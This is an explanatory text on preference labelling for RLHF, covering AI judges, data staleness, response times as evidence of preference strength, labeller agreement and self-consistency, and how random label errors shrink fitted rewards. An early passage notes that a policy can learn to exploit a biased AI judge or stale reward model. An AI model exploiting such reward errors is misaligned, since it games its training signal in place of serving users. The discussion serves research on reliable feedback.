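An AI model can label the policy's latest responses within seconds. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), developers can use these labels to train a reward model and refresh it as often as they like. In direct RLAIF, they leave out the reward model, which could go out of date, and use the AI judge's score for each response the policy trains on as the reward.

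The judge also has to give many more scores than human labelers would, since a run of 2 million episodes needs 2 million of them. These would cost up to $20,000 at a cent each, while 60,000 human labels would cost $60,000 to $600,000 by Lambert's estimate of one to ten dollars per preference. A fast judge can still be wrong. If it always prefers longer answers, it will repeat that error in every score, and the policy can learn to exploit the error just as it exploits a stale reward model.

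Training data can go out of date even without human labellers, because a language model takes time to write its responses. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which some machines write answers to mathematics problems while others update the policy. It measures an answer's age by the number of updates since the policy wrote it, and divides this into updates during writing and updates while the finished answer waits in a pool. For example, if version 10 of the policy writes half of an answer, version 12 writes the other half, and the system trains on it at version 17, the answer's average age is six updates, one from writing and five from waiting.

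When answers arrive faster than the system can train on them, the pool of waiting answers and the waiting time both grow, in line with Little's law. Li and colleagues therefore discard some answers, especially those that have waited long or that the current policy would be unlikely to generate. Their system used 47% less computing time to reach the same accuracy as one that stops and waits.

This solution doesn't work well for human labels, because discarding a label wastes someone's work rather than just the little computing time spent on a machine-written answer. The system also updates the policy directly on the machine-written answers, so their age distorts each update. A human comparison is used to train the reward model instead. It remains true of the two options the labeller saw, and it can still be useful if the policy returns to similar behaviour.

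## What response time reveals about the strength of a preference

A quick choice often indicates a strong preference and a slow one a near tie, so a labeller's response time provides information that the choice alone does not. For example, someone choosing between a working program and one that crashes will usually answer at once, but the same person may hesitate if both programs work and differ only in style.

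Recording response times requires no extra effort from the labeller, unlike asking for grades such as "significantly better". In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) point out that researchers can recover response times from time stamps even in experiments that were not designed to study them.

### The drift-diffusion model

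Psychologists explain the link between speed and preference with the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence. The evidence starts at zero, rises when the labeller notices something in favour of option A, and falls when they notice something in favour of B. After a time $\tau$ it stands at:

$$E(\tau) \;=\; v\,\tau + B(\tau)$$

The drift rate $v$ is the utility difference, meaning how much more the labeller values A than B. $B(\tau)$ is random noise that accumulates over time. The labeller chooses A if the evidence reaches $+a$ first and B if it reaches $-a$ first. A more cautious labeller has a higher barrier $a$, so they wait for more evidence and answer more slowly but more consistently.

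If $c$ is +1 for a choice of A and −1 for a choice of B, and $t$ is the decision time, their averages are:

$$\mathbb{E}[c] \;=\; \tanh(av), \qquad \mathbb{E}[t] \;=\; \frac{a}{v}\,\tanh(av)$$

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1. Dividing the first average by the second removes it:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[c]}{\mathbb{E}[t]} \;=\; \frac{v}{a}$$

The ratio is linear in the utility difference, so doubling $v$ doubles the ratio. The next table gives four cases with $a = 1$ and time in the model's own units.

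| Utility difference $v$ | Labellers choosing A | Mean choice | Mean decision time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.96 | 0.48 | 2 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 1.00 | 0.25 | 4 |

The share choosing A follows the Bradley–Terry formula with a reward difference of $2av$, so ignoring response times gives the usual model for RLHF.

The last two rows show why choices alone reveal little once nearly everyone chooses the same way. The utility difference doubles, but the share choosing A rises by less than two percentage points, while the mean decision time falls by almost half. If 50 people labelled the pair with $v = 2$, there would be a 40% chance that all of them chose A, and the result would look like that of the pair with $v = 4$. Choices are more useful for near ties. Between $v = 0$ and $v = 0.5$, the share choosing A rises from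 50% to 73%, while the mean time falls only from 1.00 to 0.92.

Individual response times vary widely around these means. In the model, the standard deviation is 0.74 when $v$ is 0.5 and 0.32 when $v$ is 2, so one quick answer is weak evidence of a strong preference. Any method that uses response times has to average out this variation.

### Asking about the same pair repeatedly

The simplest way is to repeat each query. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies a program that has a fixed amount of a person's time to find the option that person likes best. In this kind of problem, called a linear bandit, the program chooses which pair to ask about next and treats an option's utility as a weighted sum of its features. For each pair, it divides the average choice by the average decision time to estimate $v/a$, then fits the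 weights to these ratios by ordinary linear regression. It doesn't need a separate estimate of $a$, because $v/a$ puts the options in the same order as $v$.

Li and colleagues fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of people's choices and response times. They then used these models to simulate responses to the program's queries, including response times. On all three datasets, the program recommended the wrong option less often when it used both choices and response times than when it used choices alone.

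Another choice-only program concentrated on pairs it estimated to be close, because choices are most informative for those pairs. It did worse than the choice-only program that treated all pairs alike. Close pairs take longer to answer, so they used up more of the time budget, and the program could only estimate in advance which pairs were close.

### One answer for each pair

In RLHF, a pair often has only one label, so there is nothing to average. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, instead train a model to predict the mean decision time $\hat t$ for each pair from its content. With $a = 1$, the reward difference $r$ multiplied by the mean time should equal the mean choice, which suggests a simple loss:

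$$\text{loss} \;=\; (c - r\,\hat t\,)^2$$

With this loss, any error in the predicted time directly causes an error in the fitted reward. Suppose the true difference is 2, so the mean choice is 0.964 and the mean time is 0.482. If the model predicts a time of 0.40, the fitted reward difference is 0.964 ÷ 0.40 = 2.41.

Sawarni and colleagues correct for this using a rough estimate $\hat r_0$ of the reward difference, fitted beforehand to choices alone:

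$$\text{loss} \;=\; \big(c - (t - \hat t\,)\,\hat r_0 - r\,\hat t\,\big)^2$$

If the rough estimate is 1.8, the correction subtracts (0.482 − 0.40) × 1.8, about 0.148, from the mean choice. The fitted difference is then 0.816 ÷ 0.40 = 2.04, which is closer to the truth than 2.41 or 1.8. The remaining error is proportional to the product of the errors in the predicted time and the rough estimate, so it is small if both errors are modest. Statisticians call a loss with this property orthogonal.

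The researchers tested the method on artificial reward functions and on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 images that AI systems generated from written prompts. They treated the scores of PickScore, an existing reward model, as the true rewards and simulated both the choices and the response times. The orthogonal loss gave more accurate reward estimates than the simple loss or the usual loss on choices alone. In tests with linear rewards, the error of the choice-only method grew rapidly as the rewards got larger, because larger rewards produce more one-sided choices.

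All the simulated labellers followed the drift-diffusion model that the method assumes. The experiments therefore show how much response times would help if people decided this way, but they don't test whether real people do.

### When labellers want different things

Response times could also help when labellers disagree. Suppose 75% of labellers mildly prefer A, with $v = 0.5$, and the other 25% strongly prefer B, with $v = -2$. About 55% of the answers will favour A, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks A higher, although the average utility difference is 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 2 = −0.125, which favours B. Dividing the average choice by the average time doesn't correct this, because times are always positive and the ratio therefore has the same sign as the average choice.

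Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, solve this by weighting each answer by its response time. They derive a weight $w(t)$ for which the average of $c \cdot w(t)$ equals the average utility difference, however preferences are spread across the population. With $a = 1$, the weight is about 3 for an answer after 0.25 units of time, 1 after 0.5 units and 0.16 after 1 unit. The quick answers for B can therefore outweigh the more numerous slow answers for A. The method works even if each labeller is anonymous and answers only once. It assumes that all labellers are equally cautious and estimates their shared $a$ from the response times, mainly the fastest ones.

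The researchers tested the method, which uses response times as well as choices, on 13,793 real decisions by 98 people, who chose between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. They compared its estimate of the average preference with a target, the average of separate estimates for each person. On a measure of similarity where 1 is a perfect match, the method reached about 0.998, and the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only choices, reached 0.993 to 0.994. The gain is small because choices alone already gave an estimate close to the target. The target was also calculated from Bradley–Terry estimates based on choices.

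Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict a new person's next choice from up to a few dozen of their comparisons, without retraining for each person. They prove that a simplified, one-layer transformer can't adapt correctly to every new person from choices alone, even with unlimited examples, but can if it also receives average response times.

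They then tested GPT-2, a small language model, with and without response times. In simulations, adding response times raised its accuracy from 69.4% to 87.5% on people whose preferences differed from those in the training data, but lowered it from 92.5% to 90.5% on people like those in the training data. The real data came from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods, knowing they would receive one food from the chosen pair at random. Response times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 examples from people left out of training, and from 58.1% to 60.5% with four.

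These results are the better evidence that real response times contain useful information, because the network was tested on actual choices by people who were not in its training data. However, those people were choosing snacks, which requires almost no reading.

### Relative times and a test on long texts

The methods above depend on the exact length of each response time. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use only the order. They sort queries into groups within which times should be comparable, for example queries that the same labeller answered about texts of similar length. Within a group, the reward model should give a larger reward difference to the pair that the labeller judged faster. For two pairs, it learns to make this probability high:

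$$P \;=\; \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + 1} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2} + 1}$$

$s_1$ is the reward of the chosen option minus that of the rejected one in the query answered faster, and $s_2$ is the same difference in the query answered more slowly. If $s_1$ is 2 and $s_2$ is 1, the probability is 0.49. With the values swapped, it is 0.22, so training favours the larger difference for the faster answer. The Bradley–Terry model would give both cases the same probability. If a group contains only one query, the method becomes the Bradley–Terry model, so queries without a recorded time can still be used for training.

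Kaufmann and colleagues first tested this with simulated labellers who each worked at a different pace. They trained small reward models on 50 comparisons and repeated the experiment 100 times. The table shows how often the models predicted new choices correctly.

| How the researchers simulated the times | Choices only | With times | Times compared across labellers | Shuffled times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
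| Drift-diffusion model | 76.3% | 77.7% | 69.9% | 67.2% |
| Separate formula with less noise | 76.9% | 80.8% | 71.0% | 67.3% |

Using response times helped only slightly when they followed the drift-diffusion model, because individual response times are very noisy. Ignoring differences in pace made the results worse than using no response times at all.

The researchers then used real response times on long texts, which none of the other studies did. Their data came from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers, with four people judging each pair. They used one label per pair, dropped pairs in which either text was longer than 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words), and compared response times only between pairs that had the same labeller and fell in the same one of eight length groups. They trained 30 reward models for each method, all starting from an eight-billion-parameter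 language model.

On RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, the models trained with response times scored 47.2, against 52.6 for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Models trained with the pairs ranked in random order scored 47.7, so the response times were no more useful than a random ranking. On new pairs from MultiPref, the models with response times beat the ordinary model by 72.4% to 70.9%, but random order gave 72.2%. This gain probably came from the ranking loss, which reduced overfitting.

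The ranking method worked when it used better information about preference strength. Ranking pairs by how far the four labellers agreed raised the score on RewardBench 2 to 55.6. The researchers suspect that the problem was how MultiPref recorded time. The recorded time included everything its crowdworkers did, which was choosing a response, grading the strength of their preference, judging helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, and justifying their answers. Someone with a strong preference and a lot to say about it would therefore look hesitant. The experiment doesn't rule out that timing the choice alone would have been useful.

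### Other reasons for a slow or fast answer

When texts are long, reading time may hide the effect of preference strength on response time. Suppose a labeller reads 240 words a minute and compares two answers of 300 words each. Reading takes 150 seconds, and a pair that is 10% longer takes another 15. If the decision afterwards takes between two and six seconds, depending on the strength of the preference, then preference strength changes the total time by at most four seconds, which is less than the effect of the extra length.

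Researchers call the time a person spends taking in the options non-decision time. Li and colleagues assume that it is the same for every query a person answers, and in their simulations, subtracting it from response times made little difference. The assumption is plausible for choices that people can take in at a glance, but Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that non-decision time may depend on the text when the options are in language. Their method tolerates small errors in the assumed non-decision time, but they didn't test it on reading times.

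Labellers may also be slow because a comparison is difficult. If one of two proofs contains a fatal error on its last line, a labeller may need ten minutes to find it and then strongly prefer the other proof. All five methods would treat the slow response as a sign of a weak preference. The drift rate measures how quickly the labeller gathers evidence, and this speed equals the utility difference only if the merits of both options are easy to see. Grouping by length doesn't solve this, since short proofs can be hard to check too.

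Screen layout also affects response time. The lists of claims in *DxHF* slowed labellers down, though nothing suggests that their preferences were weaker. Times from different layouts are therefore not comparable as measures of preference strength.

The next table shows what each method does about four common problems.

| Method | Reading time and length | Individual pace | Distraction | Careless clicking |
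|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Subtracts a fixed time | Fits each person separately | Not handled | Random clicks partly cancel out over repeated queries |
| Sawarni and colleagues | Subtracts an assumed time and tolerates small errors in it | Not handled | Can cap very long times | Not handled |
| Echenique and colleagues | Suggest an adjustment | Assume equal caution | Very slow answers get almost no weight | Not handled |
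| Kaufmann and colleagues | Compare texts of similar length | Compare times within one labeller | Use only the order, so a long break counts no more than a short one | Not handled |
| Sun and colleagues | Not handled | Average over similar people | Not handled | Not handled |

Using only the order of response times limits the effect of distraction but doesn't remove it. If a labeller answers the phone during an easy query, the method still ranks that preference as weak. Li and colleagues suggest tracking labellers' eyes to detect lapses in attention, which would be practical in a laboratory but hardly for crowdworkers at home.

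Careless clicking does more harm when response times are used, because a fast click looks like a strong preference. With the weights of Echenique and colleagues, and $a = 1$, a click after 0.1 units of time counts about nine times as much as an answer after 0.5 units. Random clicks mostly add noise, but if a hurried labeller always picks the longer answer, weighting by response time gives that bias extra influence. Fast clicks can also distort the estimate of $a$, which depends mainly on the fastest answers. Developers would need to filter out careless labels before using response times, but a minimum time could also remove some honest answers to easy queries.

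A fairer test of response time on long texts would record when the labeller first sees each answer and when they choose, and would put any questions about grades or reasons on a later screen. Showing the answers one at a time would make it easier to separate reading from deciding, although some labellers would decide while still reading the second answer. Researchers could then check whether the time left after subtracting reading predicts how consistently a labeller answers a repeated query.

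## How far labellers agree with one another and with themselves

Researchers test how reliable labels are by giving the same query to two people or to one person twice. The agreement rate is the share of queries on which two labellers give the same answer. Self-consistency is the share of repeated queries on which one labeller gives the same answer again. Neither directly measures how many labels are correct, because for most queries nobody has a correct answer to check against.

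### What an agreement rate can show

Two people who pick at random agree on half of all two-way choices, but on only a quarter of four-way choices. Chance-corrected agreement allows for this:

$$\kappa \;=\; \frac{A - C}{1 - C}$$

Agreement corrected for chance is $(A - C) ÷ (1 - C)$, where $A$ is the agreement rate and $C$ is the rate expected from guessing. For two-way choices, an agreement rate of 73% gives (0.73 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.46. For four-way choices, a rate of 60% gives (0.60 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.47, so the two rates are about the same after the correction.

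$C$ also depends on how often labellers use each answer. Suppose two people mark replies as safe or unsafe, and each marks 90% as safe. If they labelled at random in those proportions, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the replies, so an agreement rate of 85% gives a $\kappa$ of only 0.17. This is less of a problem with comparisons, as long as the software shuffles which option appears on which side.

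Agreement reveals accuracy only with further assumptions. Suppose every two-way query has a right answer, each labeller finds it with probability $p$, and they err independently. They then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A \;=\; p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

For an agreement rate of 73%, $p$ is 0.84. Out of 100 queries, both labellers are right on about 70, both are wrong on about 3, and they disagree on the other 27. The equation has a second solution, 0.16, because two people who misread the instructions and usually pick the worse option agree just as often as two who usually pick the better one.

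The estimate also fails when labellers make the same mistakes. Suppose one query in five contains a trap, such as a confident false claim, that fools both labellers every time. Their shared mistakes count as agreement, so to reach 73% overall they only need to agree on 66% of the remaining queries. Each then gets about 79% of those right, but only 63% of all queries. Even without traps, two equally accurate labellers would average at most 84%, and less if some queries are harder than others.

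### Agreement in early language-model projects

Ziegler and colleagues had five different labellers answer one query in twenty. Two of the researchers then labelled 100 of these queries. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) continued this work at OpenAI, with labellers choosing between two summaries of a Reddit post. OpenAI then used similar methods to train its InstructGPT models to follow many kinds of instructions. Labellers on that project ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and the agreement rates appear to be based on the pairs within those rankings.

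| Project | Options | Who is compared | Agreement rate | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, positive stories | 4 | Two researchers | 62% | 0.49 |
| | 4 | Two contractors | 38% | 0.17 |
| | 4 | Researcher and contractor | 44% | 0.25 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 4 | Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 |
| | 4 | Two contractors | 46% | 0.28 |
| | 4 | Researcher and contractor | 38% | 0.17 |
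| Stiennon and colleagues | 2 | Two researchers | 73% | 0.46 |
| | 2 | Two labellers | 72% | 0.44 |
| | 2 | Researcher and labeller | 77% | 0.54 |
| InstructGPT | 2 | Two labellers who produced training data | 73% | 0.45 |
| | 2 | Two labellers who did not | 77% | 0.55 |

The last column assumes that guesses would be spread evenly over the options. The main text of Ziegler and colleagues' paper gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and contractors. The table follows the paper's appendix, which gives the same figures as the agreement between contractors and describes how the researchers measured it.

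Researchers' agreement with one another, corrected for chance, was about the same in the two summarization projects. The contracted labellers' agreement was much higher in the second. In that project, Stiennon and colleagues trained each labeller on a shared set of comparisons, explained some of their own choices, answered questions in a chat room, and dismissed the people who performed worst. They wanted to avoid the earlier project's mismatch between what researchers and labellers considered a good summary.

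The 77% agreement rate is partly due to the project keeping labellers who agreed with the researchers. It also excludes comparisons in which either person was indifferent, which are the ones people would be most likely to disagree on. The researchers' rate of 73% has a margin of error of four points either way, so the lower figure doesn't mean that they were worse judges.

In the InstructGPT project, labellers who had not taken the screening test agreed with one another more often than those who had, so high agreement did not depend on passing the test.

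Agreement is not clearly higher in newer studies. In two 2025 studies where people chose between two options, people using the plain screen in *DxHF* matched the earlier crowdworkers' label 62% of the time, and researchers at Apple picked the same web page as the designer in 49% of ranked pairs. Better models may partly explain this, because two good answers from the same model are often hard to tell apart. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues found that agreement between researchers fell from about 80% on their easiest comparisons to about 65% when both summaries came from the same trained policy.

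Agreement also depends on what people are judging. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate the similarity of 90 pairs of chatbot answers from 1 to 5, with three people rating each pair. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and, as used here, penalises large gaps between ratings more than small ones. Alpha was 0.61 for similarity of form, such as layout and sentence structure, but only 0.33 for meaning and 0.37 for overall similarity. These ratings are not preferences, but chatbot labellers face much the same problem. They can easily agree that one answer has more bullet points than another and still disagree about whether the two make the same argument.

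### Asking the same person again

If two labellers disagree, they may want different things, or one of them may have made a mistake. Repeated queries help to separate these cases. Suppose each labeller has a settled answer to every two-way query but sometimes gives the other one at random, equally often on every query. Let $a$ be the agreement rate between two labellers, $s$ each one's self-consistency, and $m$ the share of queries on which their settled answers match. Then:

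$$2m - 1 \;=\; \frac{2a - 1}{2s - 1}$$

With an agreement rate of 73% and a self-consistency of 80%, the right-hand side is 0.46 ÷ 0.60, or 0.77, so the settled answers match on 88% of queries. If self-consistency were also 73%, the settled answers would match on every query, and random error alone could explain all the disagreements. Researchers can seldom make this calculation because they measure agreement much more often than they retest labellers.

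The next table lists three studies in which people judged exactly the same material twice.

| Study | Question | Time between answers | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues, plain screen | Which of two robot videos is better? | Same session | 79% |
| Qiu and colleagues | How similar are two texts, from 1 to 5? | Same session, at least 12 items later | 67% overall, 75% form, 79% meaning |
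| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Which of two chatbot replies is better? | Three days | 68% |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because it is harder to repeat an answer exactly on a five-point scale than in a two-way choice. People may also remember an answer they gave a few minutes earlier, which raises self-consistency within a session.

For the three-day retest, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) showed ChatGPT users pairs of replies to questions they had once asked it. Only one reply in each pair drew on stored information about the person. Participants said which reply they would rather receive and whether it was much or slightly better. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices.

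| First answer | Same reply preferred three days later |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Both together | 51 of 75 (68%) |

These labellers were judging replies to their own questions, so they could hardly be wrong about what the user wanted, but they still changed about a third of their choices. Some of the changes were probably small, because a switch to "about the same" counted as a change. Strong preferences changed less often than slight ones, as expected, but with only ten people and 75 answers, the difference could be due to chance.

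Qiu and colleagues had each person rate three pairs a second time with the two texts in reverse order, giving 24 repeats per question. No repeat differed from the first rating by more than one point, whereas different people's ratings of meaning were within one point of each other only 82% of the time. If people had varied as much from their own ratings as from one another's, the chance of all 24 repeats falling within one point would have been less than 1%. Their disagreements about meaning therefore came at least partly from stable differences in how they judged it. Researchers who measured only agreement between labellers could have mistaken those differences for carelessness.

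### Different scores for similar prompts

Most published datasets contain few items that were deliberately given to the same labeller twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for accidental repeats in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, people talked to language models and scored the replies on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, people scored how harmful a prompt was. The researchers used software to find pairs of similar prompts judged by the same person, and counted the two scores as conflicting if they differed by at least 15 points. The median labeller gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of these pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. They conclude that inconsistency is routine and not confined to a few unreliable people.

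The PRISM figure doesn't support this conclusion, because the software matched the prompts, while the labellers had scored the replies. If a labeller asks two models the same question and gives the good answer 90 and the bad one 40, that counts as a conflict, even though the labeller has done what the task requires. Of the 136 conflicting pairs the researchers list in detail, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical replies.

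It is also unclear which pairs the median describes. The table that reports it lists 136 conflicts among 683 pairs, a rate of 20%. A median of 56.4% fits better with a larger set of 43,933 pairs in the appendix, where 54.9% conflict. In that set, the conflict rate stays between 54% and 55% whether the prompts are only loosely similar or exactly the same. This suggests that the scores depended mainly on the replies, because closer matches should have produced closer scores if people were scoring the same thing twice. Ghafouri and colleagues instead present the steady rate as a sign that the result is robust.

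In 44 of the 136 cases, the prompt, the reply and the model were all identical, yet the same person's scores differed by an average of 35 points. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers selected these cases because the scores conflicted, and they don't report how many identical repeats received similar scores. The cases therefore show that labellers sometimes contradict themselves badly, but not how often.

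PluriHarms provides better evidence because its labellers scored the prompts themselves. But it contained only seven pairs of similar prompts, and in four of those the prompts differed in ways that should affect the score, such as the age of a child at risk. According to the one researcher who classified them, the other three pairs made the same request in different words.

| Request worded in two ways | Average scores | Labellers whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
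|---|---|---|
| Where bank executives studied | 6 and 6 | 5% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48 and 49 | 22% |
| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 80 and 65 | 24% |

Over the three pairs, 71% of the responses stayed within 15 points. For the app request, more than a fifth of the labellers changed their score by over 30 points, but some went up and others down, so the average hardly moved and hid the inconsistency. The new wording of the reactor request lowered the average score by 15 points, either because it sounded less alarming or because labellers saw a real difference between the prompts that the researcher had missed.

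### Why answers vary

Researchers can't tell from a dataset alone whether a labeller clicked carelessly or changed their mind after thinking about it. To find out why answers vary, they have to change the person, the time, the wording or the difficulty of the query, and see which of these affects the answers.

| Cause | When one labeller answers again | Between labellers | Evidence that would point to it |
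|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | Occasional changes, even on easy queries | Occasional disagreement, even on easy queries | Wrong answers where the right one is obvious |
| Fatigue or drift | More changes late in a session or after weeks | More disagreement as time passes | Different results over time on a fixed set of queries |
| Unclear instructions | Often the same answer | Lasting disagreement | Agreement rises when someone explains the criterion |
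| Near ties | Frequent changes | Frequent disagreement | Changes concentrated where preferences are slight |
| Differing values | Mostly the same answer | Lasting disagreement | Disagreement remains when both understand the criterion |
| Opinions formed on the spot | Changes with wording, order or mood | Disagreement without a stable pattern | A new wording of the same question changes the answer |

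Slips are the easiest to test for. Qiu and colleagues included pairs of identical texts. Labellers gave these the top rating in 46 of 48 cases and never rated them below 4, so inattention can't account for much of the disagreement in that study. In PRISM, a user scored a chatbot's word-for-word repetition of their message at 1 on one occasion and 47 on another. The user probably hadn't read the reply properly when giving it 47.

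To detect drift in labellers' standards, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from the same early model in most batches. If standards had shifted, the labellers' preference between these two sources would probably have shifted too, but it stayed roughly constant. This check only covers the group as a whole, because individual changes could cancel out if, for example, one labeller became stricter about accuracy while another became more lenient.

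Some inconsistency is normal when two options are nearly tied. If a labeller has a 73% chance of choosing A each time, two independent answers to the same query will match only 61% of the time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found a similar rate, 59%, for slight preferences. Stiennon and colleagues found lower agreement on their hardest comparisons, which also fits this explanation.

Separating unclear instructions from differing values is harder, because both can produce answers that stay consistent for each labeller but differ between labellers. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one labeller may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on, yet each could repeat their own answers exactly on a retest. They suggest interviewing labellers about how they interpret the criteria, or testing whether particular groups answer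 certain items differently from what their other answers would predict. If labellers still disagree once they understand a criterion in the same way, they probably have different values.

People can also understand the criteria in the same way but weigh them differently. Ziegler and colleagues describe labellers having to choose among summaries when one is inaccurate, another is repetitive and a third is incomplete. They suggest asking what is wrong with a summary instead. Two people who disagree about its worst fault may still agree that both faults are real. Numerical scores add another source of disagreement, since two good labellers may rank the same texts alike while one consistently gives higher scores.

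Discussion can show how much disagreement comes from misunderstanding. When Stiennon and colleagues talked through their comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Talking probably wouldn't have resolved differences in values, so most of the original disagreement probably came from oversights, near ties or different readings of the task. But these were colleagues working towards a shared definition of a good summary, and some may simply have given way. The result is therefore weak evidence about how strangers would judge political or moral questions.

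Ghafouri and colleagues emphasize opinions formed on the spot as an explanation for inconsistent labels. They draw on a 1964 study by Converse, who found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political questions months apart. Some respondents apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative. Labellers may do the same when scoring a routine greeting. When asked, for example, whether a celebrity is a good role model, they may have several relevant opinions and answer according to whichever comes to mind first.

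The researchers attributed 25 of their 44 contradictions to the absence of any opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, 4 to confusion about the task, and 1 to a real but unsettled view. This is weak evidence about what labellers were thinking, because the researchers inferred the cause mostly from the content. They assumed that nobody has a stable preference about greetings, and classified every contradiction about generic messages as a case of no opinion. Four of their published examples include a score of exactly 50, which some people may use to mean "no opinion" or "no strong view".

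In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent half of labellers scored prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average. Leaving out the least consistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts, so inconsistency may not be random error that averages out. But someone who scores most prompts near 100 has little room to vary, so part of the link between consistency and higher scores may come from the scale itself. Labellers' background, politics and personality explained little of the inconsistency, so a project could not screen it out by selecting on those traits.

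### Why consistent AI labellers can still be wrong

Software can be far more consistent than people. A reward model with fixed parameters always gives the same text the same score. A language model acting as a judge is less consistent, since its choice may depend on which reply comes first. Developers can reduce this effect by running the judge in both orders and averaging the scores.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared automatic evaluators with users on 291 pairs for which the user had a strong preference. A language-model judge picked the user's preferred reply 59.6% of the time, and a set of existing reward models averaged 58.8%, although both received the user's stored information. Always guessing the more popular type of reply would have scored about the same. In the retest three days later, users repeated 74% of their strong preferences.

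The evaluators also erred in one direction, choosing the personalized reply much more often than users did. Adding similar judges may not correct this kind of error, since models trained on similar data are likely to share it. Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer, and the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs. Two copies of the judge agree on every query, but each is right only 60% of the time. The two people in the first example agreed on only 73% of queries, but each was right 84% of the time.

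## What unreliable labels do to the reward model and the policy

How much damage unreliable labels do depends on whether labellers err at random, share a misleading habit, or want different things.

### What random errors do to the rewards

Suppose a labeller knows which option they prefer but records the opposite answer with probability $q$, whatever the options are. This probability is the flip rate. If $P$ is the probability that the labeller would choose A without such slips, the expected share of labels for A is:

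$$P_{\text{observed}} \;=\; (1-q)\,P + q\,(1-P) \;=\; q + (1-2q)\,P$$

If 10% of labels are flipped, a response A whose true reward is 4 higher than the alternative's receives 88.6% of the labels instead of 98.2%, and fitting the Bradley–Terry model to that share gives a reward difference of 2.05. With a true difference of 1, A receives 68.5% instead of 73.1%, and the fitted difference is 0.78.

| True reward difference | Fitted, 5% flips | Fitted, 10% flips | Fitted, 20% flips |
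|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 1.42 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 2.65 | 2.05 | 1.32 |
| No upper limit | 2.94 | 2.20 | 1.39 |

As long as the flip rate is below 50%, the better option still gets the higher fitted reward, but large reward differences shrink the most. With 10% flips, the better option can't get more than 90% of the labels on average, so the fitted reward difference stays below 2.20 however much better that option is.

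The policy can still change, because training maximizes average reward. Suppose a chatbot's bold answers are worth 4 more than a plain answer half the time and the same otherwise, while its careful answers are always worth 1.5 more. Bold answers are better on average (2 versus 1.5). If labellers compare each answer with the plain one and flip 10% of their labels, the reward model's fitted averages are 1.02 for bold answers and 1.12 for careful ones, so training favours careful answers.

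These figures treat each pair separately, but a reward model fits all pairs at once. If labellers also compare options between the plain answer and the best one, the small differences shrink less than the large one and add up to more than 2.05. The fitted reward difference is then a compromise between that sum and 2.05.

Random errors also make each label less informative. For a close pair and a flip rate of $q$, a project needs about $1/(1-2q)^2$ times as many labels to be equally sure which option people prefer. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 2.8 times at 20%.

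When labels are scarce, random errors can leave a lasting mistake in the reward model. Suppose only five labelled pairs show a certain behaviour, and labellers would reject it 73% of the time. The chance that at least three of the five labels favour it anyway is 13% if no labels are flipped, and 18% if each label has a 10% chance of being flipped. The reward model may then score the behaviour too highly, and training can push the policy towards it.

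### Allowing for random answers

Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, which is not the same as a flip rate of 10%. A random answer matches the labeller's real preference half the time, so 10% random answers produce only 5% flips. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used the same allowance and wrote it as:

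$$\hat{P}_e \;=\; 0.9\,\hat{P} + 0.05$$

This is the formula above with $q$ set to 0.05. The software applies it to the reward model's prediction $\hat{P}$ before computing the loss, which keeps the prediction between 5% and 95%. Without the allowance, one mistaken label on a pair with a fitted difference of 10 adds 10 to the loss, and training shrinks the difference to lower the loss. The allowance reduces the label's contribution to 3, and a slightly smaller difference would then hardly lower the loss.

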